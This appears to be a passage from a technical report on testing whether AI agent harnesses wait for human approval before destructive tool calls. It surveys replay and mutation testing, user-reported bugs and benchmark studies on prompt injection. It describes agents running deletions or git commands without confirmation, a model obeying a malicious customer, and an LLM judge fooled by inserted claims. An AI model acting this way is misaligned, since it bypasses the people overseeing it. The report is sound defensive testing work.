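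When Joshi scored his harness against his checklist, it passed S1 and T2 but failed T3, because it had stored a model reply as complete even though the reply stopped without the usual end marker. A test that treated that entry as the end of the reply would have accepted a destructive call from the truncated reply. The log should therefore record why each reply ended, and the translator should treat a reply with no recorded reason as truncated.

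## Catching regressions in a new harness version

Suppose a developer rewrites a harness's approval code and accidentally drops the "wait", so the new version behaves like the faulty twin. This is a *regression*, a fault introduced by changing something that used to work. The developer runs the checker on 500 logs the team kept from last month, and all of them pass. The old version wrote those logs, so they would have passed whatever the developer had changed in the harness. Re-checking old logs can reveal a mistake in the checker or the rule, but it doesn't run any of the new harness's code.

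The developer needs logs from the new harness version, and can get them by running it with a scripted or real model, or by replaying part of a recorded run through the new code.

### What stored runs can still test

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a framework for testing whether a change has made an agent worse, and works out which tests need new runs. Three of its six kinds of test can work entirely from stored runs. One of these, the contract check, tests whether a run obeyed a stated rule, so it can test ordering rules. Bhardwaj argues that a violation in a stored run is always real, because the agent actually produced that run. This assumes the record is accurate, and the violation can be attributed only to the version that made the run.

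Comparing two harness versions requires runs from both. The old version's runs can come from storage, which halves the number of new runs, but the new version has no stored runs yet. Bhardwaj advertises cost savings of 78% to 100%, but the 100% figure comes from analysing stored runs, so a team can't save that much on the first test of a new harness.

AgentAssay normally counts a regression as a drop in the pass rate larger than a chosen margin. But if a rule requires approval before each deletion, a single unapproved deletion fails the new version, regardless of how the old version behaved.

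After editing the checker or the rule, a developer can run the old and new versions on every stored log and list the verdicts that changed. If the team has added a 15-minute limit on approvals, the list shows which past approvals now count as expired. Joshi does something similar with permission decisions. He keeps a table of verdicts, re-runs it after every change, and requires someone to approve each verdict that differs.

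Tests on old logs can't show whether the translator can read logs from the new harness version. If the new version renames its "tool started" entry and the translator skips entries it doesn't recognise, the checker finds no deletions and passes every run. The translator should raise an error for an unknown entry type, and at least one test should use a log from the new version that contains a deletion.

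### A scripted model and a scripted person

A scripted model returns replies that the tester wrote in advance, so it requests the deletion every time. A real model might list the backups and stop, and the test would then check nothing. The person's answers need a script too. This test covers the missing "wait":

```python
def test_deletion_waits_for_approval():
    model = ScriptedModel([
        tool_call("c2", "delete_backup", "17"),
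        text("Backup 17 is gone."),
    ])
    run = start_harness(model, tools={"delete_backup": fake_delete})
    run.until_idle()                     # everything left is waiting
    assert not started(run.log, "c2")
    run.answer("c2", "yes", who="dana")
    run.until_idle()
    assert check(translate(run.log)) is None
    assert started(run.log, "c2")
```

Each harness needs its own version of the helper functions. `fake_delete` records the call without deleting anything, and `until_idle` runs the harness until it can only wait for an external event. The faulty harness starts c2 while `until_idle` is running, so the test fails at the first assertion. The last assertion is needed because a harness that never runs any tool would satisfy the approval rule.

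If the scripted person answered as soon as the question appeared, the approval might reach the log before the faulty harness started the deletion, and the test would pass despite the fault. A fixed half-second pause before the answer would usually prevent this, but not on a busy machine. In Joshi's tests, timed actions instead wait for a named message from the harness, and a local server holds each scripted reply until the test releases it.

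Other scripts use the same two model replies and change only what the person does.

| The scripted person | What the log must show | A mistake this should catch |
|---|---|---|
| approves after a delay | approval, then one start | the harness doesn't wait |
| approves immediately | approval, then one start | the harness loses an early answer |
| refuses | no start | the harness treats any answer as "yes" |
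| doesn't answer for 24 hours | no start | a timeout approves the call |
| approves, then presses Stop while c2 is queued | no start | the queue ignores withdrawals |
| approves after a restart | approval, then one start with the same arguments | saving and reloading changes the call |

For the queued call, the script can keep another tool running, provided the harness runs one tool at a time. Otherwise c2 starts within microseconds of the approval and the Stop arrives too late. The 24-hour case needs a *fake clock*, a replacement for the computer's clock that the test moves forward. Joshi uses one to run minutes of retries in milliseconds. But he also says a fake clock that hid a real wait was one reason his unit tests passed while the installed application was wrong.

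A scripted model can also misbehave on demand. After a deletion is refused, it can retry the deletion as a shell command or reuse the id of an approved call. Real models may do these things too rarely to test.

Scripted replies should arrive in the real model service's format, so that the harness's own parsing code runs. Joshi's self-assessment used a scripted service of about 170 lines. But a harness that supports several services has several parsers, and coverage easily becomes uneven. Joshi's 150 scripted fault scenarios give 187 runs over four formats, so most scenarios run on only one format. The runs are split 114, 47, 22 and 4 among the formats. A regression in the least tested parser could change a call id or drop an argument before the approval code receives it.

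### Replaying a recorded incident

Partial replay can feed new code the arguments that caused trouble in a recorded incident, which a tester may not have thought to put in a script. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool for this. The developer marks each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle records the input and output every time the agent passes one. On replay, the developer chooses which points run live with new code, and the others return their recorded outputs.

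In one of the six incidents, a tool was asked to sell about $1,000 of shares but treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The replay takes the model's first reply from the recording, so the tool receives the same request again. The new tool code then runs live, and its new limit should block the sale. The other incidents involve a refund as large as an order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file.

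Chawla and Koul tested three versions of the code on each of six incidents: one without a guard, one with a guard, and one with a harmless edit. In every incident, their tests failed the first version and passed the other two. They compared this with tests that *stub* everything, meaning that every model and tool call returns its recorded output. Those tests failed all three versions in every incident, because the tool's code never ran and the recorded unsafe result came back whether or not a guard existed.

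Chawla and Koul built six small agents to match documented types of failure rather than using incidents from real use. They replaced the model with fixed replies and wrote the guards and the tests together. They say the six results validate the mechanism but don't measure how many faults it would find in general.

### Mutants of the guards

To test for faults other than missing guards, Chawla and Koul made *mutants*, copies of the guarded tools with one small planted mistake each, such as `>` changed to `≥`. A test *kills* a mutant if its verdict on the mutant differs from its verdict on the unmodified tool.

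| What happened to the mutants | Number |
|---|---|
| Killed by the partial-replay tests | 51 |
| Survived because no test built from these recordings could kill them | 110 |
| Survived because they changed only output that the tests ignore | 31 |
| **Total** | **192** |

The tests with everything stubbed killed none.

The 110 mutants changed code that the recorded input never reaches, or changed a guard in a way that makes no difference for that input. If the limit is $5,000 and the recorded sale is worth $190,000, `>` and `≥` both block it. Only a recording of a sale worth exactly $5,000 would show the difference. The 31 others still blocked the unsafe action but changed a detail such as a status label. No surviving mutant let the recorded unsafe action through.

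Excluding the 110, the tests killed 51 of the remaining 82, or 62%. The rate may differ for a team's own approval gate, but faults can survive there for the same reason. If Dana approved every deletion in the recordings, a gate that accepts approval from anyone will pass on every recording. To catch this fault, the team needs a recording or script in which someone without authority clicks "approve".

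### Why partial replay can miss a change of order

Chronicle numbers the calls to each tool separately and returns the first recorded output for the first call, the second for the second, and so on. If the new code calls a stubbed tool more or fewer times than the old code did, the replay stops with an error. But Chawla and Koul acknowledge that it doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if each tool is still called the same number of times. Suppose the recorded run called `ask_person` once and then `delete_backup` once. If the new code calls `delete_backup` first and then `ask_person`, and both are stubbed, the replay raises no error because each is still called once.

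Chawla and Koul suggest fixing this with a short code computed from the order of the stubbed calls, but the version they tested doesn't include it. A team can already catch the change by running the ordering checker on the log that the new harness writes during the replay. This works only if the harness's own code writes the entries live, because the recorded log would show the old order.

A recorded approval also comes back instantly, whereas the real person may have taken a minute. Replay can therefore hide a missing "wait", just as a scripted person who answers too quickly can. For an approval test, it's safer to take the model's replies from the recording and control the person's answer with a script.

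There are some other practical limits:

- Chronicle doesn't yet record tool calls that run in parallel, so it can't reproduce faults that depend on two calls overlapping.
- A tool that runs live in a replay really acts. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox for destructive ones.
- Recorded replies may no longer fit. If the new gate blocks the deletion, the model's next recorded reply might still be "Done, backup 17 is gone".

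Chawla and Koul handle the last problem by running the second model call live too. With their simulated models, this makes no real requests, and a pass over all six incidents takes 3.6 milliseconds. With a real model, each test would make one real request, unless the developer also stubbed that call and checked only what the tool did.

### Runs with a real model

Live runs show how the new harness handles unscripted model replies. To test approvals, the team uses a throwaway environment and gives the agent a task that requires a deletion, while a script answers the approval requests. The checker then runs on the log as usual. These runs are also worth repeating when only the model changes, because a new model may format its calls or combine them with text differently.

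Live runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex tasks on a leading model. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, about three cents each, so a team with short tasks would pay far less. A live run may also never reach the code that changed, for example if that code handles a connection that drops while an approval is open and the connection doesn't drop during the run.

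Joshi forces such events with a relay, a small program between the harness and the real model service that can delay, cut or refuse a request. He ran nine scenarios three times each, all with one small model. It would be good for an approval test to include a relay that cuts the connection just after the model requests a deletion, since the retried reply may reuse the old call id.

### Crewroom's byte-identical recordings

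A developer who reorganises code usually wants its behaviour to stay exactly the same. Joshi has a strict test for this in his own harness, a desktop application called Crewroom:

1. Write a scripted scenario for each situation.
2. Record everything the harness does in it, including its requests, events, log lines and exit codes.
3. Plant small mistakes in a throwaway copy until the recordings catch every one.
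4. Confirm that three runs of the same code give byte-identical recordings.
5. Change the code, and undo any change that alters a recording.

Step 4 takes some work because many things vary between runs. Joshi replaces the clock, fixes the random numbers, uses one time zone and gives each run a new temporary folder. The complete set takes about four minutes to run.

The planted mistakes show whether the recordings are sensitive enough. When Joshi swapped the order of two parallel results, 20 scenarios no longer matched. Three planted changes to the engine, the part that runs the agent's loop, broke 35, 16 and 8 of the roughly 40 situations in another group. The recordings also caught a retry limit changed from four to three. Joshi planted all of these mistakes himself, and none that he describes concerns approvals. A developer could plant the mistakes from the table of scripts above, one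 at a time, and add a scenario for any that no test catches.

Ordinary scenarios cover little of a harness. Joshi counted 62 places where the function that runs a turn can exit or jump to another step. His 65 general scenarios reached only 16 of them, and the fault scenarios reached the rest. An approval check on the normal path could be missing from any of the other paths.

The method is still untested for its main purpose. Joshi has built the recordings and shown that they catch planted changes, but he describes moving code with the recordings as a check as "not yet exercised". It is therefore unknown how many real regressions they would catch, or how often a harmless change would cause a false alarm.

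A recording also preserves existing faults. If Crewroom had started deletions too early when Joshi made the recordings, a correct gate would now fail the comparison. The ordering checker should run on each new set of recordings before anyone accepts that set. It should read the harness's original log, because some of Joshi's recordings have parallel messages sorted into call order.

### Crewroom's self-assessment

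Joshi scored the Crewroom harness against his own checklist, with no second rater. Eleven items held, 14 failed and 5 went untested. The 14 failures come from only 12 separate observations, and a single counterexample failed an item even if its other parts held.

Joshi used a mode that never asks for approval, so the results can't show whether Crewroom waits for a person before it deletes something. He also used a scripted model on a route that isn't Crewroom's main one, and ran most scenarios only once. He gives no details for four of the failed items, which concern permission rules, shell commands, credentials and outside content.

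### Real faults that tests caught

Planted mistakes show only that a test can fail. Crewroom's tests also found faults that nobody had planted:

- **A timeout that didn't stop the command.** The harness reported "timed out after 3s", but the command ran on, finished its side effect and held up the turn for 45 seconds. Joshi saw this in one run. The Ctrl-C that left a command running is a similar fault. A rule that no command produces an effect after the log records its end would catch both, if the log or the tool records the effect.
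- **Wrong information after a restart.** When Joshi tested an approval request that was open during a restart, the model received the wrong text afterwards. He lists a likely form of this among his corner cases, where the closing process answers "cancel" and the harness reads that as a refusal. The approval rule passes because nothing was deleted. A rule that every recorded refusal must follow a person's click would fail.
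- **A misread command.** A change that let more shell commands run without asking also made the permission code misread some whitespace characters. A review pass found this, and Joshi closed the gap. It is the clearest regression of the three, since a change to the harness caused it.

None of these was a deletion that started before its approval, so they are evidence for testing harnesses in general more than for this rule.

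In one of Joshi's cases, tests failed unnoticed because the default test command didn't run them. Crewroom's engine can run directly or behind a connection to another process, and the command covered only the direct mode. Every check that did run passed. According to the self-assessment, 24 of the 65 general scenarios still don't run over the connection. If an approval request travels over it in real use, the test has to use it too.

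Joshi also reports a test of the Stop button that failed once in ten grouped runs, with no cause found. Developers often re-run such a test until it passes, which is risky for an ordering rule because a missing "wait" can cause occasional failures. They should keep the log of the failed run and read it before calling the test unreliable.

### Reported faults that a test would have caught

The following faults reached users. The rules given with them would have exposed them if the log recorded the events those rules refer to. We can't estimate from user reports how common such faults are, because users report only the faults that reach them, and teams have little reason to publish the ones they catch before release.

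**Cursor's "ask" setting.** Cursor, an AI code editor, lets users install *hooks*, small programs that run before a command and return "allow", "deny" or "ask". In *Hook ASK output not stopping agent*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user of version 2.3.37 reports that the hook log showed "ask" but the command ran anyway. Another report, *Hooks*, includes a script to reproduce this and says that "ask" still worked in version 2.1.50. A reply there, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirms the bug and dates it to between versions 2.2 and 2.3. Users continued to report it up to 2.6.11. The rule is:

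`always ( hook_ask(c) → ( (not start(c)) weak-until allow(c) ) )`

Under this rule, once a hook has returned "ask" for a call, that call can't start until a person allows it. The user's script is already most of a regression test. It returns "ask" for any command beginning with `rm`, and the agent tries to delete a temporary file. If nobody answers, the file must still exist. A test that read only the hook log would have passed, because the hook correctly returned "ask".

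In *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, a user reports that Cursor 2.5 removed a setting that required confirmation for certain git commands, and that the agent then ran `git reset` and `git checkout` without asking. The refined approval rule would catch this if the checker has its own list that labels both commands as destructive. If the checker took its list from Cursor's settings, the update would have removed those labels too.

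**A question and an edit in the same reply.** A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, describes in *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests* how the agent asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited a file before the user could answer. The question was only text that the model had written, and the same reply contained the edit request, which the harness carried out. This is one user's account, and the agent's apology in it isn't evidence of the cause. The rule is:

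`always ( question → ( (not start_edit) weak-until user_message ) )`

Questions are hard to recognise. Searching the text for "Shall I" would miss "OK to go ahead?" and might match a quoted sentence. If every edit needs an approval event, the refined rule catches the fault without reading the text. If the user's settings allow edits without approval, the harness acted within them, and only the rule about questions would fail. A scripted model can produce the same reply every time, so this case is easy to test once the team has decided what should happen.

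**Claude Code's "ask" list.** Claude Code has separate lists of commands to allow, ask about and deny. Anthropic documents the order as deny first, then ask, then allow, so a command on both the ask and allow lists should produce a prompt. Yurukusa, in *This Claude Code Bug Has 17 Upvotes and 18 Comments*, describes an issue, open since August 2025, in which allowing all shell commands made Claude Code ignore an ask entry for `rm`. The reposted report *Bug* describes `git commit` and `git push` running without a prompt on 3 December 2025, although both were on the ask list and had always produced one before. Both accounts are second-hand, and Yurukusa also promotes a set of hooks as the remedy, so the cause remains uncertain. The rule is simple:

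`always ( (start(c,h) and ask_list(h)) → once person_allow(c,h) )`

The translator could easily hide this fault. Claude Code would probably log the command as accepted, with the settings as the source. If the translator turned that entry into a standing grant for all shell commands, the refined rule would pass. Only a person's answer should count for a command on the ask list, so the formula uses `person_allow`.

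**A lost approval.** Some faults leave the approval rule intact and stop the run. Suppose a harness shows the question, then clears the place where it stores the answer, then starts waiting. If the person clicks "approve" before the clearing, the harness erases the click and waits forever. Nothing happens without approval, so every safety property passes. The missing rule is a liveness property:

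`always ( allow(c,h) → eventually ( start(c,h) or withdraw(c) ) )`

The Python test above would normally miss this fault because the person in it answers after the harness has started waiting. The script with the immediate answer would catch it, because c2 still hasn't started when `until_idle` returns. But that script may miss a harness that doesn't wait, so a test suite needs both timings.

*Stuck Waiting For Approval* describes a run in Cursor 2.4.31 that waited for an approval with no button to click. Someone replied that this is a known issue in which the dialog sometimes fails to appear. The log would probably show an unanswered request, just as it would if the person were away, and the one-hour deadline on approval requests would flag both cases. A script that stands in for the person and answers through code never needs the button, so a test for this fault has to operate the real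 window. Joshi found the same gap in Crewroom, where unit tests passed while the installed application was wrong, partly because no test checked what was on the screen.

Agno's *HITL confirmations propagate to tool execution on deserialization* (August 2026) announced a fix for human-in-the-loop (HITL) approvals in its agent library. An approval now reaches the right tool after the library saves a waiting call and loads it again. The announcement doesn't describe what users experienced before the fix. The refined rule's "same call" clause would catch an approval that reached a different call, and the liveness rule for lost approvals would catch one that reached no call. The script in which the person approves after a restart covers both cases.

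Ordering rules wouldn't have caught every reported problem. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. The key now closes the comment field. In the old version, the log could contain a genuine approval from the right person, followed by edits that it covered, so every rule in this report's refined form would pass. To find the problem, a test has to press the keys and check that no approval appears in the log.

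## What ordering checks have found in recorded agent runs

Researchers have checked thousands of agent runs against ordering rules, mostly to detect attacks or score models rather than to find bugs in a harness.

### Five approval rules on public recordings

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, from October 2026, tested approval rules on runs that other researchers had published. Most came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. AgentDojo's agents do banking, travel, office and Slack tasks, and each recording includes whether the attack succeeded. A second collection, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each a series of calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful final call. The third, R-Judge, has 571 agent records labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

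The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring an approval at some point in the run before a particular kind of call. The rules cover calls that are destructive, switch off a protection, make a payment, send data to someone else, or change a device or a setting. The researchers checked all the runs with their own script and also checked the STAC runs with MonPoly.

| Recordings | Runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
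|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo rows are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Across the 22 models with such recordings, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs.

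STAC contains no benign runs, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with its 71.8%. The figure for R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe records concern what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or private information, and checking the order of calls doesn't help find those.

### Why so many benign runs set off an alarm

AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the rule "a risky call needs an earlier approval" fails whenever the agent makes a risky call. The check therefore only detects whether a risky call occurred. The researchers acknowledge that a keyword list would have given the same verdicts without temporal logic.

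The rules flagged more benign runs in the tasks where they detected more attacks. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs, because an agent sends money both when its user wants to pay a bill and when an attacker has hijacked it. In the travel tasks, where agents rarely send money or messages, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

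The alarms on benign runs are false only as evidence of an attack. The agent made a risky call that nobody had approved in a separate step, so it did break the rule. A team would have to decide whether the user's first message can count as approval. In the earlier example, "Clear out old backups" was too vague to count, but "pay 50 dollars to this account" names the payee and the amount, and asking again would probably annoy the user.

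In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the last harmful call, and in another 17.7% it did so at that call. The typical lead was one tool call. A gate could have used that lead to stop the attack, but any risky call sets off an alarm, so some of the early alarms may have come from ordinary steps in the user's task.

### Rules that refer to data

Suppose two banking runs contain the same three calls, which read the inbox, list past transactions and send money. In the first run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the list of transactions. In the second, it goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. The type of call can't separate these runs, so the researchers wrote a rule about the payee:

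`always ( transfer(p) → once known_payee(p) )`

An account counts as known if an earlier record in the run listed it as a sender or recipient. A similar rule for AgentDojo's office tasks, called "workspace", flags an email only if its recipient hasn't appeared in an earlier result as a contact, participant or sender.

| Tasks | The rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
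| Banking | any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | a payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace | anything sent or shared | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace | an email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Each row gives the result of one rule, so the banking figures are lower than those for all five rules together. The samples of benign runs are small. Banking had only 25, so the drop from 44.0% to 24.0% means that alarms fell from 11 to 6. The researchers also pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models, and the payee rule removed 75 alarms and added none. It couldn't have added any, because it flags only a subset of the payments the broader rule flags. The tiny p-value they report for this comparison is therefore less impressive than it looks, although 75 fewer alarms is a real improvement.

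The improvement is smaller when the other rules also run, since a benign run often triggers more than one. Across all four kinds of task, adding both data rules cut benign alarms from 29.0% to 24.2% of runs, while detection fell only from 69.9% to 69.4%. Rules like these also depend on where the earlier records came from, because records that an attacker can write to are unreliable evidence.

### Better labels, more alarms

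The researchers labelled tools by keywords in their names and checked these labels against ones they had assigned by hand to 54 tools. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 47 tools (87.0%). The keyword method found all seven destructive tools but wrongly labelled two others as destructive, and it missed two of the six tools that send data out. Over all five classes, 90% of the keyword labels were correct, and they included 84% of the labels assigned by hand.

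When the researchers corrected the labels of those 54 tools, detection on AgentDojo rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but benign alarms also rose, from 29.3% to 43.9%. The log contained no approvals, so each tool newly labelled risky added alarms on both attacks and ordinary work. In a log with approvals, a properly approved call would pass however risky its label, so correcting the labels should add far fewer benign alarms.

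A more cautious labelling, which left out any tool that matched several classes, gave 69.0% and 26.0%. The headline figures depend a fair amount on the labels, so a team's own tools may well give different rates.

### Why the approvals are missing

The search of tool names might have missed approvals recorded in another form, so the researchers also searched the users' messages. This search included 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which another language model plays the customer. The benchmark's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing the database.

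| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the risky or database-changing call | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the logs contain no approvals for any search to find. STAC has longer conversations, and a strict search found words of permission in 39 of its 483 attacks. In only three of those attacks did the words come before the harmful call, and a later approval could not have controlled it.

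In 1,039 τ-bench runs, the user explicitly confirmed the change before the agent made it. Each confirmation answered an agent message that contained no tool call, so it was a reply to a proposal and not part of the original request. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a checker that looked only at tool calls would have missed all of these confirmations.

The 52.5% isn't a compliance rate. About 89% of the τ-bench runs changed the database, so roughly four in ten of the runs that changed it had no confirmation the search could recognise. In some of those runs the agent may not have asked for confirmation, and in others the customer may have agreed in words the search didn't cover. The census also doesn't check whether the customer confirmed the same change the agent then made.

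τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the researchers couldn't measure detection on it. They suggest that a collection with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attack labels would be the most useful addition. That seems right, since the approval rule could then pass some risky calls and fail others.

### A twelve-field log

The researchers propose that every event in a benchmark's log should carry twelve fields:

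| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| When and by whom | `timestamp`, `actor`, `session_id` |
| What happened, and to what | `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` |
| Where the data came from | `source`, `trust_domain` |
| Permission | `approval_id` |
| Effect | `state_before`, `state_after` |

The three collections record the tool and the action, and in some runs the object and the recipient. None has real timestamps, so the researchers could test rules with time limits only on logs they wrote themselves. MonPoly gave the right verdict on all 1,400 logs in one such set, which is good evidence that the monitor works but not evidence about real agents. Speed shouldn't be a problem, since MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second. It used at most 14 MB of memory.

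The twelve fields aren't quite enough for the refined approval rule. A developer who adopts the list should add a call id, a copy of the full arguments, and a separate field to show whether an event is a request, a start or a finish.

### Following a procedure

Elkoussy and Perez tested whether models follow a procedure given in the prompt. Their July 2026 benchmark for AgentLTL has twelve task templates, with procedures such as repeating a step until a total passes a target, or using one tool for odd numbers and another for even numbers. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the right order from the names.

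For each task, a program works out the correct sequence of calls and turns it into rules in six layers:

| Layer | What its rules require | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | the right tool for the case, and not the other one | 2 |
| Arguments from the prompt | values that the prompt states directly | 1.5 |
| Global order | all the required calls, in the expected order | 4 |
| Pair order | one particular call before another | 3 |
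| Call counts | each tool the expected number of times | 3 |
| Exact arguments | every argument, including computed values | 1 |

A version of the backup example shows how approvals affect the *compliance score*, the weighted share of rules obeyed. Suppose the procedure is `list_backups`, then `ask_person`, then `delete_backup`. It could have one global-order rule, two pair-order rules, three count rules and three exact-argument rules, whose weights add up to 4 + 6 + 9 + 3 = 22.

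An agent that deletes the backup and then asks for approval breaks the global-order rule and one pair-order rule, with a combined weight of 7, and scores 15/22, or 0.68. If the agent asks first, the person says no and the agent correctly stops, the missing deletion breaks the global-order rule, one pair-order rule, one count rule and one argument rule, with a combined weight of 11, and the run scores 0.50. The unapproved deletion scores higher because "before" in AgentLTL requires both calls to happen. The precedence pattern, by contrast, is satisfied if the second call never happens. The score suits tasks in which every step is compulsory, as in the benchmark.

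The researchers tested seven models on tasks that needed 2 to 50 calls, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The second and third columns are for runs without blocking.

| Model | Global-order rules passed | Correct answers | Compliance without blocking | With block-and-warn | With soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
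| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

Global order was the weakest layer for every model. But the rule is very strict, because one missing or misplaced call out of fifty breaks it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the answers right while passing only 15.3% of the global-order rules, so in most of its runs the exact order can't have mattered to the result. When a task is to process each item in a list, an agent can often process the items in any order or at the same time. Elkoussy and Perez report that models batch calls that the procedure requires in sequence. Such mistakes are much less serious than deleting something before the deletion is approved.

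Under *block-and-warn*, the harness refuses a call that would break a rule and sends the model a warning. Compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the two that had scored highest without blocking. *Soft-block* also refuses the call, but ends the run after repeated violations. It was the worst setting for three models according to the table, but for four according to the paper's text. Ending a run early lowers its score because the remaining steps never happen. Under an approval rule, however, a run that stops before an unapproved deletion would pass.

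Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train Qwen3-4B, a small model. The score made up half of the reward, with the rest split between correct answers and closeness to the expected calls. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while calls per run fell from 50 to about 9. Compliance was expected to rise because the score was part of the reward. On two templates held out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, which is better evidence that the model learned something general.

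In a separate experiment, three models answered questions about where a function or class was defined in a Python project. The rule required every file or function name in the answer to have appeared in an earlier tool result. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs, but none of those correct answers passed the rule. The model had probably answered from memory, as Elkoussy and Perez suggest, since the effect varied with the project's popularity. Testing only the answers would have missed this. More runs passed with a stricter prompt, largely because the models refused to answer and a refusal contains no names to check.

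### Policy rules with and without enforcement

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, from December 2025, describes Agent-C, which checks rules before each call. The researchers tested it on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Under one of its "before" rules, the agent may look up an order only after finding the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer. The history of calls doesn't show who owns the order, so Agent-C checks the shop's database.

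If a proposed call would break a rule, Agent-C doesn't run it and has the model produce another. It can return an open model to the exact word where the call went wrong, but it has to ask a closed model for a new call. If several attempts produce no allowed call, Agent-C returns an error.

The researchers used 165 ordinary tasks and wrote 34 adversarial ones, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. The table shows the share of runs that broke no rule with Agent-C switched off.

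| Tasks | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, retail | 115 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary, airline | 50 | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial, retail | 17 | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial, airline | 17 | 47.1% | 78.4% |
| All | 199 | 77.4% | 83.7% |

The paper's headline figures, in the last row, match an average over all 199 tasks. On ordinary tasks both models' rates are about 86%, so GPT-5's lead in that average comes entirely from the 34 adversarial tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the malicious customer wanted in 5 of the 17 retail cases. Both models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to their successors.

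With Agent-C on, both models followed the rules in every run. This is expected, because Agent-C blocks any call that breaks the rules and the researchers score the runs by those same rules. The result is good evidence that the blocking works, but it can't show whether the rules express the policy correctly.

τ-bench has no approval tool, so the researchers added one called `action_confirmed`, which only records that the customer agreed. A model could call it without asking the customer and still satisfy a rule that requires confirmation.

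With blocking, the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. This measure counts a run that finished the task but broke a rule as a failure, so part of the rise may come from runs that would have finished without blocking. The change was larger for weaker models. Qwen3-32B rose from 25.5% to 53.3% on the ordinary retail tasks, but its average time per ordinary task also rose, from 333 to 480 seconds.

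The researchers also tried DynaGuard, a language model that reads the written policy and judges each call. With Qwen3-32B on the same retail tasks, 77.1% of runs conformed, and the agent completed 9.6% of tasks within the rules. In one run, DynaGuard let the agent reveal an order to a customer without first checking the customer's identity. A "before" rule reliably catches this error because someone has already specified which call must come first.

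### Effects that tool calls don't show

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal logic to decide whether an agent finished its task and whether an attack succeeded. Its benchmark, RAS-Eval, has 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks. The paper reports how much of each task the agents completed and how many attacks succeeded, but does not count ordering violations separately.

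One of its experiments is still useful for anyone who checks event logs. The researchers checked the same runs three times and gave the checker less information each time.

| What the checker could read | Attacks it counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Tool calls, and the state of files and services throughout the run | 93.8% |
| Tool calls, and the state at the end only | 73.9% |
| Tool calls only | 47.0% |

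The attacks succeeded as often as before, so the checker that read only tool calls missed about half of them. It missed every attack hidden in a tool's own code, because the log showed an ordinary tool call. Checking the final state helped with many of those, but not when the damage was temporary. In the paper's example, a script creates a forbidden folder during the run and a later step removes it.

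Fu and colleagues also compared their temporal-logic checker with a language model that judged runs from their records. They altered the records without changing what the agent had done, for instance by adding a claim that the run was secure. At least one of four such changes reversed the model's verdict on security in 25.4% of runs, and on whether the task was complete in 38.5%. The checker's verdicts stayed the same because it reads only events and states. Code seems clearly better than a model for checking a rule that a team can write down exactly.

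An agent wrote 956 rules for what counts as completing a task, and the researchers revised 128 of them after spot checks, mostly because they were too strict. Ordering rules generated this way will probably raise similar false alarms, so they are worth reading before use.

### How each study would score the faulty twin

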